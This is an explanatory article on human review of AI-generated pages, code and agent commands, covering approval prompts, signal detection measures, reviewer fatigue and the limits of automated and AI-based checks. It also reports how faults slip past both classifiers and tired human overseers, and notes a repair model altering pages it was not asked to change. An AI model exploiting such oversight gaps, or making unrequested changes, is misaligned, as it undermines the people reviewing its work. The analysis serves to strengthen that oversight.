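# Human review of AI-produced interfaces and outputs, and its limits when reviewers tire

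## What a human review step is and where it sits

Human review is a person's inspection of an output before anyone accepts it, releases it or runs it. Factories, publishers and software teams have long relied on it. People now also review the web pages, app screens, documents and code changes that AI systems write, and the commands they run on a user's computer. Software usually tests these outputs first, and a person then reviews those that pass. Engineers and regulators often call this a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and note that the European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight as a primary way of reducing risk. They also warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends largely on what the reviewer is shown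 and in what form.

### From generation to release

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own over many steps, to build a new checkout page. The page needs an address form, a discount code box, a running total and a payment button. The agent writes the code, tries it and revises it. Software then runs automated checks. A fixed test might fill in the form, press the button and confirm that a receipt appears, while a second AI model might compare a screenshot with the shop's design. Work that fails goes back to the agent, and the rest goes to a person, who accepts it or returns it with comments. The shop releases the page to customers only after the reviewer accepts it. If the discount code lowers the total on the screen but not the amount charged to the card, a receipt still appears, so the page passes the checks and the fault reaches the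 reviewer.

A team at Adobe uses a similar arrangement to keep pricing and promotional pages current across more than 90 countries and 30 languages, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Agents build and verify the pages, and engineers receive finished pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review before they are merged). Anthropic makes the coding agent, Claude Code, and published the account to promote one of its features, so it is better evidence of the arrangement than of its results.

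Each stage is a gate that work cannot pass until a stated condition holds. If the system itself enforces the condition, the gate is structural and works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It makes sense to put the quickest gates first. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes this order for reviewing research packaged for AI agents. Mechanical checks take minutes, an AI reviewer's scaled-down experiments take hours or days, and human reviewers come last and take days or weeks. Under this plan, the human role shifts from verification to judgement. The danger is that a reviewer of the checkout page who believes verification is over has little reason to type in a discount code.

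*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a standard design for an AI critic in which an objection returns the findings to the agent, and the agent's next delivery goes through without another review. A human reviewer who works this way doesn't learn whether the fault was fixed. Release may also need a separate decision. Under the checklist in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a document can leave the drafts folder only after a person confirms, among other things, that someone opened and read the rendered version and that publication has separate approval.

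A recorded approval may come from an AI rather than a person. On GitHub, where teams store code and review pull requests, the AI reviewer Copilot only leaves comments by default, and these do not count towards required approvals, but teams can configure it to approve. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if someone asks Copilot to write a pull request, that person's approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it.

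### What the reviewer sees

"Review" can mean checking at least three things: a finished interface or document, a code change, or a single action awaiting approval, and the discount fault looks different in each.

A reviewer of the finished interface sees the page as a customer would. They can spot bad layout and wrong wording by looking, but they have to use the page to check its behaviour. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* instructs agents to render the result, exercise the core interactions and confirm that the state really changes, because a page that loads may still not work. To find the discount fault, the reviewer has to enter a code, pay, and compare the charge with the total. For a document, the equivalent first step is to open the rendered file, though the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* adds questions that the reviewer can't answer from the layout, such as whether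 the material claims have support.

A reviewer of a code change sees a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends going one file at a time, commenting on particular changes, marking each file as viewed, and then approving the pull request or requesting changes. A progress bar counts the files viewed but doesn't measure how carefully the reviewer read them. In the diff, the discount fault is a line that sends the undiscounted amount to the payment service. A reviewer who knows that the line matters can see the cause, but the diff doesn't show the page itself.

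The reviewer's job also changes with the size of the output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a programmer accepting one suggested function from a programmer receiving a patch after an agent has edited several files, run commands and revised its plan. In the second case, the agent has made many choices that the reviewer did not watch. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so they want people involved while the agent is still running.

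That involvement usually takes the form of an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows an example titled "Bash command" (an instruction to the computer's command line), with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can answer yes, yes with no further questions about commands of that form, yes with a switch to automatic mode, or no. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, mostly run without a prompt. A reviewer can't see the discount fault in these prompts, because every command that goes into building the page is ordinary. Prompts are better suited to catching actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a database or uploading private files.

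Fewer people now see these prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) handles most approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend another way to reduce the number of prompts, called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and the person then judges the whole unit as a diff. This suits actions that someone can still undo afterwards, but it doesn't help with a payment that has already gone out.

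### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

A reviewer can err by passing a faulty item or flagging a sound one. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. Neither rate is much use alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates a reviewer's skill from the reviewer's readiness to object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model. Each item gives the reviewer some evidence that it is faulty. The amount varies, forming one bell curve for sound items and another for faulty items, which overlaps the first but has a higher average. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. In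 the paper's worked example, the peaks are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation above the lower peak, so the reviewer flags 93% of the faulty items and 31% of the sound ones. A higher threshold would reduce both figures. Flagging more faulty items and fewer sound ones requires less overlap between the curves.

Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point where the curves cross:

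d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d' of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag items. Fatigue researchers also use d' and c. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* reports both because each can affect accuracy independently.

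Suppose a rested reviewer of checkout pages catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Then d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Later in the day the hit rate falls to 60%, which could happen in two quite different ways.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, less ready to flag | 60% | about 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
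| Later, less able to tell | 60% | about 24% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The reviewer whose false alarms fell to 3% still distinguishes good pages from bad as well as in the morning, but now demands more evidence before objecting. The reviewer whose false alarms rose to 24% has become worse at telling them apart. A manager who counts only the faults caught would see the same decline in both and might choose the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when industrial inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, the usual reason is a change in response bias, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

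False alarms distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, but only if there are enough of them. If a reviewer hardly ever flags sound work to begin with, the false-alarm rate has little room to fall, and the two become indistinguishable. The formula fails when the rate is exactly zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common repair adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to each total, before dividing. Also, d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and simple yes-or-no verdicts cannot test it.

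Someone running a live review can't calculate either rate from the approval log alone, because the log doesn't record which items were faulty. A 95% approval rate could come from a reviewer who makes no mistakes on work that is 5% faulty, or from one who rejects one item in twenty at random.

### How many faults get through

An escaped fault is one that passes every check and reaches users or takes effect. For an automated check followed by a person, the expected number is

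escaped faults = N × q × (1 − g) × (1 − h)

where N is the number of outputs, q the share of them that are faulty, g the hit rate of the automated check and h the hit rate of the person. Let there be 1,000 checkout pages, 5% of them faulty, and an automated check that catches 80% of the faults. Of the 50 faulty pages the check stops 40, and ten go on to the person. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% catches six, so four escape. If the hit rate is 20%, eight escape, which is not far from the ten that would escape with no reviewer at all.

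If the automated check passes every sound page, the reviewer in this example receives 960 pages, of which only about 1% are faulty. That rarity by itself makes people miss more faults. The rested reviewer, who stops 80% of faulty pages and 10% of sound ones, would stop eight faulty pages and 95 sound ones. After the shift in criterion, the same reviewer would stop six faulty pages and about 29 sound ones. Colleagues who have to answer the mistaken objections may well prefer the stricter criterion, so the drift towards approval isn't necessarily laziness.

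The multiplication is valid only if the person catches faults the automated check missed as often as faults in general, and if somebody repairs whatever either of them flags. There is some evidence against the first assumption. Anthropic showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers and ran its automatic classifier on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%. The classifier missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. This is a vendor's test of its own product, and six is a small number, but it suggests that commands that got past the classifier were also more likely to get past people.

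Knowing that work has passed a check can also make a reviewer less likely to catch its errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts). So h in the formula should be the hit rate of a reviewer who knows the work has already passed, which is probably lower than that of someone who inspects the same work without knowing this.

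The software developer Glyph argues in *What Is Code Review For?* that people are bad at catching bugs and that code review exists to pass on a team's habits and to reveal failures of process. He says that if reviewers keep seeing one type of bug, the team should build a test that stops it. The formula partly supports this. If g rises from 80% to 90%, a reviewer with a hit rate of 20% lets four faults through, as many as the 60% reviewer did with the weaker check. But this works only for faults that someone can write a test for, and somebody has to notice them first.

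### Why a reviewer's hit rate falls

"The reviewer got tired" can mean several different things, each with a different remedy. Fatigue is a general loss of capacity after long or demanding work, and rest repairs it. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. It appeared within three minutes in one task that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe, so a good night's sleep beforehand is unlikely to prevent it, and shorter stints are more likely to help. Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or item that recurs without consequence, which is a reason to show fewer of them. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has been reliable, and showing reviewers evidence of its mistakes is the obvious remedy to try.

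Everyday terms blur these distinctions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is closer to habituation than to fatigue. Glyph separates "vigilance fatigue", the strain of having to stay alert all the time, from "alert fatigue", in which too many false positives leave people unable to judge reports of possible bugs. One person can experience several of these in an afternoon. A break can help tell them apart, though only roughly. A reviewer who comes back sharp was probably tired or had been watching too long, while one who approves the first prompt of the next morning without reading it has more likely become habituated or complacent.

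## What automated checks catch in an AI-made interface and what they leave

An automated check compares an output with the rules of a programming language, a list of expected results, a published standard, an earlier picture, or what a model has learned about design. It catches only the faults that this comparison reveals. The shop's test of the checkout page checked only for a receipt, so it missed the discount fault.

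### Builds, type checks and functional tests

A build turns source code into something a browser can run, and it fails if a file is missing or the code breaks the language's rules. A type check reads the code without running it and compares each use of a value with the kind of value the programmer declared, so it catches the error when an agent sends a customer's name to a function that takes a price. A failure from either check nearly always needs attention, although type checkers sometimes reject code that would have run correctly. Neither check catches the discount fault, because the full price and the reduced price are both valid numbers.

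Whether a page builds and displays is only a minimal test of its quality. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) compared ten AI tools that make websites and apps from a written brief. Each tool got up to two attempts per brief, and each attempt allowed up to two repairs of errors that stopped the page from displaying. The researchers kept the first page that displayed in full. Every tool could produce a working page under these rules, but when designers and other professionals compared the pages in pairs, they chose the best tool's pages 67.5% of the time and the worst tool's 38.9%.

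A functional test carries out a list of actions on the running page and compares the result with what the test's writer expected. For example, it might enter a 10% discount code, pay for a $50 order and check that the charge is $45. That test would catch the discount fault. But if the agent that wrote the page also writes the test, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Functional tests also raise false alarms over harmless changes. A script that looks for a button labelled "Pay" fails when the agent renames it "Pay now".

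Some newer checks use an AI agent instead of a fixed script. Kolthoff (2026), in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, describes an agent that takes a requirement in ordinary language, navigates an app on its own and decides whether the app meets the requirement. Jung and colleagues list two benchmarks that automate similar work on generated pages. WebGen-Bench uses an agent to navigate the finished site, while FrontendBench runs tests in an isolated environment and agrees with experts about 90% of the time. That figure applies to specific behaviours, so it doesn't show whether the page as a whole suits its purpose.

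### Accessibility checkers

A page is accessible if people with disabilities can use it. The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of criteria from the web standards body W3C. A rule checker compares the page's code, as the browser has rendered it, with rules that developers derived from those criteria. It can catch an image with no text description for blind users, a link with no text, or grey lettering on a grey background.

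The best of these tools raise few false alarms. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes how staff ran axe-core, a free checker, on more than 300 course and research pages. They resolved over 1,000 separate issues and found no false positives. The checker could not determine whether an image's description was correct or whether a screen reader would read the page in a sensible order, and it struggled with text over a photograph.

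Published estimates of how much rule checkers find run from about a sixth to 57%, and much of the gap comes from what people count. The highest figure is from *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* by Deque, which makes the rule checker axe-core. Deque compiled the results of customers' first audits, in which both software and people looked for faults on more than 13,000 pages. The software found 57.38% of the 294,958 issues, but those issues fell under only 16 of the 50 criteria in the audits, or 32%. A form with ten unlabelled fields has ten issues but breaks one criterion, and the faults that software finds easily are also common. Low contrast made up 30% of all the issues, and the software found 83% of them. It found about 2% of the keyboard faults, such as a button that nobody can reach without a mouse, and none of the 9,553 faults in focus order, the order in which the Tab key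 moves through a page.

Deque argues that the number of issues is a better measure of the work needed to fix a site. That seems right for planning repairs, but the count is a poor guide to whether people can use the page, since one unreachable payment button matters more than ten faint captions. In slides reproduced in Roselli's *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (2022), Steve Faulkner attributes the jump from a consistent 30% to 57% to the change in calculation. He also crosses out criterion 4.1.1, which deals with badly formed code. WCAG 2.2 dropped that criterion, as HTTP Archive, a project that surveys how people build websites, notes. The figure from Deque's table falls to 53% without that criterion, and to 37% if contrast is also excluded.

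The Coverage figure also depends on which criteria are counted. In *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools* (2025), Thomas Fischer, Björn Lundell and Jonas Gamalielsson studied widely used checkers on Swedish public websites and found that together they covered a sixth of the criteria. Another team found that one popular tool covered 13 of 86. The list of 86 includes the strictest level of the standard, which Deque's list of 50 leaves out. Dividing Deque's 16 criteria by 86 gives 19%, close to the share Fischer's team found.

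In other studies, researchers plant the faults. For *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, a UK government team put 142 barriers on a page and ran 13 tools over it. The best tool found 40% of them and the worst 13%. Jared Smith, in an email quoted by Moore (2017), objected that many of the barriers had little or no effect on users. Deque (2022) claims over 80% for "semi-automated" testing, though a person does part of the work. *Flow-A11y* (2026) puts independent estimates for real-world failures at roughly 30–57%. The 57% matches another of Deque's own figures, so 30–50% is probably a safer expectation for issues on ordinary pages.

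Automated checkers catch an even smaller share of the faults that appear only when someone uses the page. In *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) built 682 small test cases for ten criteria that tend to need manual or interactive testing. In a University of Skövde press release, *Hundreds of thousands are excluded from public authorities websites*, Fischer recommends running several checkers in parallel. The best combination Zhong and colleagues could find, 65 rules from eleven checkers, caught 33.5% of the failures in their test cases, and 30% of what it reported was wrong. Many of the test cases are unusual, so there may be fewer false alarms on ordinary sites.

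Their own system does better by operating the page. An AI agent presses keys, moves the focus, reads the output of a simulated screen reader and compares the results with written instructions for each criterion. On 197 elements from 54 real pages, which accessibility experts and researchers had labelled, it found 79% of the faults, and 93% of its reports were right. It caught nearly all the missing descriptions and unclear links, but only 53% of the keyboard and focus faults and 50% of those involving cues and feedback, such as error messages. The test used saved copies of the pages and left out elements that needed a live server, so it doesn't cover steps such as processing a payment.

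### Comparing screenshots

A screenshot comparison checks a picture of the new page against an approved one and reports where they differ. It is good at catching changes that nobody asked for. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one in a repair experiment. An AI model was given 85 pages on which one element didn't match the rest, along with 40 clean pages, and told to fix whatever was out of place. The model repaired 95% of the faults without any hint about where they were. The comparison showed that it had also changed more than 1% of the pixels on 12% of the clean pages. A person who saw only the new version of a page would have had trouble noticing these changes.

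Comparing a screenshot with an approved one flags any difference, intended or not. Today's date, a new price or a slight change in font rendering can trigger a report. Teams can set a tolerance to reduce these false alarms, but the check then misses small faults. The approved screenshot also serves as the standard for correctness, so a fault already in that screenshot will pass every time.

A new page has no earlier version to compare it with, but if a designer has drawn it, software can compare the result with the drawing. Benchmarks for turning designs into code work this way. Sun and colleagues note that on one of them, GPT-4o scored 98.2 for reproducing text and 85.5 for positioning it correctly. Many generated pages come with neither a drawing nor a specification, so an automated check can use only the screenshot.

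### Vision models as judges

A vision model takes the screenshot and an instruction such as "find anything wrong with this page". It compares the page with what it learned in training, and the page's elements with one another. *ScreenProof* measures how well this works on phone screens. Sun and colleagues started with the code of a clean page, changed one thing and recorded exactly where the changed element appeared. They made three families of fault:

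- General faults are wrong in any design, such as text running off the screen or two elements overlapping.
- Local style faults make one element unlike the rest of its page, such as one button with sharp corners among round ones. They include parts taken from another company's design system.
- Text layout faults include touching letters and words broken in the middle.

The main test has 2,765 screenshots. Of these, 920 have a general fault, 1,238 have a local style fault and 607 are clean (120 real screens and 487 generated ones). A separate test for text layout has 367 faults. A model scored a hit only if it drew a box that closely matched the faulty element.

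The five frontier models flagged 18–62% of the clean real screens and 18–82% of the clean generated ones, with Gemini 4 Argon lowest and Claude Opus 5.5 highest on both. The models found 47–72% of the text layout faults. Opus found the most, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages in that test. The models detected an icon from another design system in only 5–19% of cases.

When Sun and colleagues put design questions to frontier models in words, the models got 28 to 31 out of 31 right, so general ignorance of design doesn't explain these results. The models did worse when they had to decide whether an unmarked page had any faults. Foreign icons are a special case, because many look normal on the page and only someone who knows the brand's conventions would object. Of 62 sampled icon faults, 43 were of this kind. Opus found three of those 43, and the other four models found none.

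The researchers also trained a small critic, ProofJudge, on 17,285 labelled examples, 42% of them clean. It reached an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.37 for Gemini 4 Argon, the best frontier model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a model's boxes that are right, with recall, the hit rate. ProofJudge flagged 2% of the clean real screens and 9% of the clean generated ones. It found 59% of the general faults, more than any frontier model, but only 25% of the local style faults, while Argon found 41%.

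A confidence threshold, which acts like a human reviewer's response criterion, does much to keep ProofJudge from flagging clean pages. Without the threshold, ProofJudge flagged 58% of the clean generated pages, and its F1 was 0.46. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Argon.

ProofJudge's lead warrants caution because the same software made the faults in its training set and in the test, although on different pages. The researchers had also seen test scores for several versions of the critic before choosing one. The order reversed on OwlEye, an older collection of 600 real Android screens, half of them with display problems. Argon scored 0.86 and ProofJudge 0.72, while flagging every screen would have scored 0.67.

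Some of the labels are wrong too. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, or 18%. Some "clean" pages had a fault, and some of the injected changes were hidden or still looked fine. Leaving these items out changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01. Sun and colleagues did not measure a human baseline and leave a study with designers to future work. People also miss faults, so the 59% doesn't show whether the critic is better or worse than a designer.

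### A thousand pages through the critic

Sun and colleagues suggest using such a critic as a first pass, so that a person reads only the pages it flags. In the earlier example, the person instead saw the work that had passed. How useful this is depends on how common faults are. Two AI judges that looked only for general defects found them on 2 of 24 generated pages in one batch and on 7 to 9 of 64 in another, or 8–14% across the two batches. Most of the defects in the second batch were overlapping elements. The judges make mistakes, so 10% is a reasonable but rough estimate.

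Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pages are faulty, each with exactly one general fault, and the critic flags a page whenever it finds the fault. ProofJudge would then flag 59 of the faulty pages and 81 of the 900 sound ones. A person would receive these 140 pages, and the other 41 faulty pages would go unread. Any of the 59 that the person missed would also get through.

Both assumptions affect the estimate that 41 faulty pages would pass unread. If the faults were all local style faults, the number would be 75. It could also be lower than 41, because the 59% counts only faults that the critic boxed correctly, and the critic may also flag a faulty page for the wrong reason. The published totals give some idea of how often this happens. In the main test, ProofJudge flagged 42% of the pages, which works out at about half of the faulty ones, but it boxed only about 40% of the faults correctly.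 The person would therefore open some faulty pages with a box drawn around the wrong element.

The same calculation gives very different workloads for other judges, and for the real screens in OwlEye.

| Judge and type of fault | Pages sent to a person | Faulty pages among them | Faulty pages unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofJudge, injected general faults | 140 | 59 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, injected general faults | 200 | 38 | 62 |
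| Claude Opus 5.5, injected general faults | 787 | 49 | 51 |
| ProofJudge, OwlEye | 296 | 71 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, OwlEye | 348 | 96 | 4 |

The OwlEye figures count whole screens, so they don't depend on the assumption about boxes. They come from apps built by people, with faults such as missing images and overlapping text. A team whose pages fail in those ways would do better with Argon, if it could have someone read 348 pages, 252 of which have no faults. Opus saves the reader very little work and misses half of the injected faults.

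### What is left for a person

Together, these checks don't establish whether the page does what was asked, whether its content is true, whether its error messages and empty screens make sense, whether a disabled person can complete the task, or whether the page looks good. A better check can answer one of these questions to the extent that somebody can write down the right answer or connect the check to a record of it.

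Agents like Kolthoff's can already partly check a page against a written request, but requests leave a lot out. The briefs in *UI-Bench* were 150–180 words long and deliberately gave no layout instructions. A brief for the checkout page might ask for a discount code box without specifying whether the discount applies to delivery. The agent building the page will choose one or the other, and a check based only on the brief can't show that the choice is wrong. Someone who knows the shop can, and their answer can then become a functional test.

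It is harder to check automatically whether the content is true. A page that offers free returns within 30 days will pass every check described here even if the shop allows only 14. A shop could connect a check to its price list and returns policy, and software would then compare the page with them more reliably than a tired person would. But if the page describes a cake as safe for people with nut allergies and no record covers it, someone has to ask the baker, because even a more capable model would lack that information.

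Error messages and empty screens are a better prospect for automation, although rule checkers do badly on them (in Deque's audits the software found none of the 668 error-identification faults) and *ScreenProof* used single still screens. An agent can submit a form without a postcode, or open an empty basket, and see what appears. A language model could probably judge whether "Error 402" would help a customer. It can't determine from the page whether a customer whose payment timed out can safely try again, because that depends on how the shop's payment system treats repeated charges.

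The UK government's accessibility monitors move through each page with the Tab key and no mouse to find out whether a disabled person could buy something, according to *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*. Agents could take over much of this routine work. *TaskAudit* (2025) describes one that carries out tasks in mobile apps to find faults that ordinary checkers miss, but Zhong and colleagues report that it still raises false alarms and does not carry out its tasks reliably. They also cite research in which computer-using agents did much worse at everyday tasks once they had to use assistive technology. So an agent may fail to buy something with a screen reader even when the page is not at fault, and a blind customer may still get lost on a page where the agent succeeded. The UK Department for Education's *Accessibility tools and testing* advises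 teams to test with people who have different access needs where they can.

Questions of taste have no correct answer to check against. Jung and colleagues collected 4,075 votes from 194 designers, developers and researchers, who compared pairs of pages without knowing which tools had made them and chose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The study did not use automatic image scores as its main measure because they can contradict human preferences, though it mentions one predictor, trained on webpages, that correlated at about 0.85 with people's ratings within its own data. AI judges also differ in strictness. When Sun and colleagues had two of them score the same real app screens out of ten, one gave an average of 8.0 and the other 5.4.

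An automated check could be trained on what most people like, but a shop may want to look different from most shops. House style is also hard to check automatically, because a model can apply only the conventions it knows. In *ScreenProof*, frontier models correctly answered 91–99% of questions about Google's well-documented design language, but only 14–32% of those about the phone maker Honor's, which has little public documentation. A small shop's house style may not be written down at all. The owner could write some of it down for a checker, but would still have to look at the page to decide whether they liked it.

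## How many faults a rested inspector finds

A person who inspects an interface alone usually finds between a fifth and a half of its usability problems, the features that confuse or obstruct users. Most of the evidence comes from heuristic evaluation, an inspection method that dates from 1990. The inspectors in the early experiments judged only one or two interfaces each, so their results are a reasonable baseline for measuring any later decline.

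### Inspecting against a short list of principles

In a heuristic evaluation, an inspector checks an interface against a few general principles, or heuristics. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, used nine, such as "Provide feedback" and "Prevent errors", because existing collections of guidelines had about a thousand rules and intimidated developers.

In *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen has each inspector work alone, normally for one or two hours, and go through the interface at least twice, first to get a feel for how it flows and then to examine individual elements. Inspectors write down each problem separately and name the principle it breaks, because saying that they dislike something isn't enough. They compare notes only after everyone has finished, so that they don't influence each other's lists. An inspector of a checkout page might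 note that customers can't remove a discount code after entering it, and that a declined card produces only an error number.

Nielsen and Molich ran four experiments with people who were not usability experts. They compared each person's report with a list of known problems and gave credit even for incomplete descriptions.

| Interface | Inspectors | Known problems | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
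| Teledata, an information service, shown as ten screens | 37 students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, a telephone directory service, described on one page | 77 magazine readers, mostly computer professionals | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's telephone service | 34 students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a telephone service for bus passengers | the same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

The telephone services were harder to inspect because each message disappeared as soon as the system had spoken it. A reviewer can look at a web page again, so the detection rate for the checkout page is probably closer to the higher figures. Detection rates also varied widely between problems. In Mantel, 95% of the inspectors noticed that the system overwrote the telephone number the user had just typed. Only 12% noticed that Transport arranged some information by the company's internal departments instead of by bus number. Nielsen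 and Molich saw few false alarms but did not count them formally.

Trained inspectors find many more faults. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared inspectors with different backgrounds. On a banking service with 16 known problems, non-specialists found an average of 22%, usability specialists 41%, and specialists who also knew that kind of interface 60%, according to figures in Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. Inspectors were more likely to find serious problems than minor ones, but they had trouble applying the principles about exits and user errors. Rule checkers also do badly on error handling, so both may well miss faults there.

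Picking out a good inspector from past results is harder. Among the 34 students who judged both Savings and Transport, scores on one service explained only a third of the variation in scores on the other, even though the services were similar. Strong inspectors missed some easy problems, and weak ones found some hard ones.

### The formula for several inspectors

Because different people find different problems, a group finds more than any one member. Nielsen and Landauer describe this with a formula:

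found = N(1 − (1 − p)^i)

Suppose an interface has N problems and an average inspector working alone finds a share p of them, leaving 1 − p unfound. If each additional inspector, working separately, misses the same share of what is left, two inspectors leave (1 − p)² unfound, and i inspectors together find N(1 − (1 − p)^i) problems. In six heuristic evaluations, p averaged 34%. At that rate, on a checkout page with 30 usability problems, one inspector would find about ten, three would find about 21, and five would find about 26.

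The result depends heavily on p. Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to each group that inspected the banking service, and their values of p give these shares:

| Inspectors | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 21% | 51% | 69% |
| Usability specialists | 38% | 76% | 91% |
| Specialists who also know the type of interface | 58% | 93% | 99% |

The 69% for five non-specialists is too high. It is a share of the 12 problems that the formula estimated from the non-specialists' results, but the interface had 16 known problems. The estimate was probably low because non-specialists found some problems so rarely that the curve levelled off early. On these figures, five non-specialists would find about eight of the 16.

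The same arithmetic converts these results, which are for individual problems, into a hit rate for faulty pages like the one used in the earlier calculation of escaped faults. A reviewer who finds any one problem can send the page back. If a page has three problems and the reviewer has a 34% chance of finding each, the chance of stopping the page is 71%. If only one fault remains, the chance is 34%, and between six and seven of the ten faulty pages that got past the automated check would escape. The 80% assumed for a rested reviewer of checkout pages therefore looks optimistic for usability problems. Finding the discount fault depends instead on whether the reviewer tries paying with a code and compares the charge with the total, because anyone who does both will find it.

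The formula can also estimate how many problems nobody has found yet. Suppose two inspectors find ten problems each, and 16 different ones between them. Then the share each inspector finds is p = 2 − 16/10 = 0.4 and the total number of problems is N = 10/0.4 = 25, so about nine remain. Nielsen and Landauer warn that these estimates vary widely with two or three inspectors and become reasonably stable with about six.

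They also acknowledge that the formula is a simplification. It treats each discovery as independent and uses one average p, though some problems are much easier to find than others. This can make its estimates much too high. Suppose half the problems on a page are obvious, and an inspector has a 60% chance of finding each of those and an 8% chance of finding each of the rest. The average is still 34%, but three inspectors would find 58% of the problems instead of the 71% the formula predicts, and five would find 67% instead of 87%.

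### Why inspectors' lists differ

People who evaluate the same interface by the same method tend to report different problems, which is called the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found it among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. The usual measure is any-two agreement, the number of problems that two people both report divided by the number that at least one of them reports. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies.

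Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found a median agreement between evaluators of 27%. In one comparison, four teams reported 162 problems in a calendar program, but only one appeared on all four lists. Some of this disagreement arises because evaluators choose different tasks or watch different users. When they watched the same users, median agreement rose to 59%. In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four people still noticed different problems when they analysed the same four recordings of test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one.

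Low agreement between inspectors can be consistent with Nielsen and Landauer's formula. If two inspectors each find a random 34% of the problems, they will agree on about 20% of what they report, since the expected agreement is p/(2 − p). In the Mantel experiment, where p was 38%, this calculation gives 23%, but Sauro lists the actual agreement as 45%. The inspectors agreed more than they would have by chance, presumably because nearly everyone saw the obvious problems and hardly anyone saw the obscure ones. Inspectors who miss the same problems will find fewer as a group than the formula predicts.

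The total number of problems, N, is also hard to establish. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the evaluator effect partly to criteria so vague that people accept anything as a usability problem. Without a fixed list of problems, researchers usually divide the number each evaluator found by the number found by anyone in the group. Sauro points out that a lone evaluator always scores 100% by this measure, and that two evaluators can't average less than 50%. Published detection rates are therefore likely to be too high, especially those from small groups.

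### Specialists and AI models on the same screens

*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025) gives some idea of how large this error can be. The researchers gave four experienced inspectors and two AI models 16 screenshots of a prototype for assessing children in intensive care, to check against Nielsen's later list of ten heuristics. They then merged duplicate reports and rejected those that did not describe a real defect.

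The four specialists individually found 16, 19, 34 and 30 defects. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 63 valid reports and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, made 82. ChatGPT often reported the same defect again under a different heuristic or on a later screenshot, so it found considerably fewer than 82 different defects. Together, the specialists and models found 127 different defects, and the recall figures in the table are shares of that total.

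| Inspector | Different defects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists together | 72 | 91.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini | 55 | 82.9% | 43.3% |
| ChatGPT | 52 | 82.0% | 40.9% |

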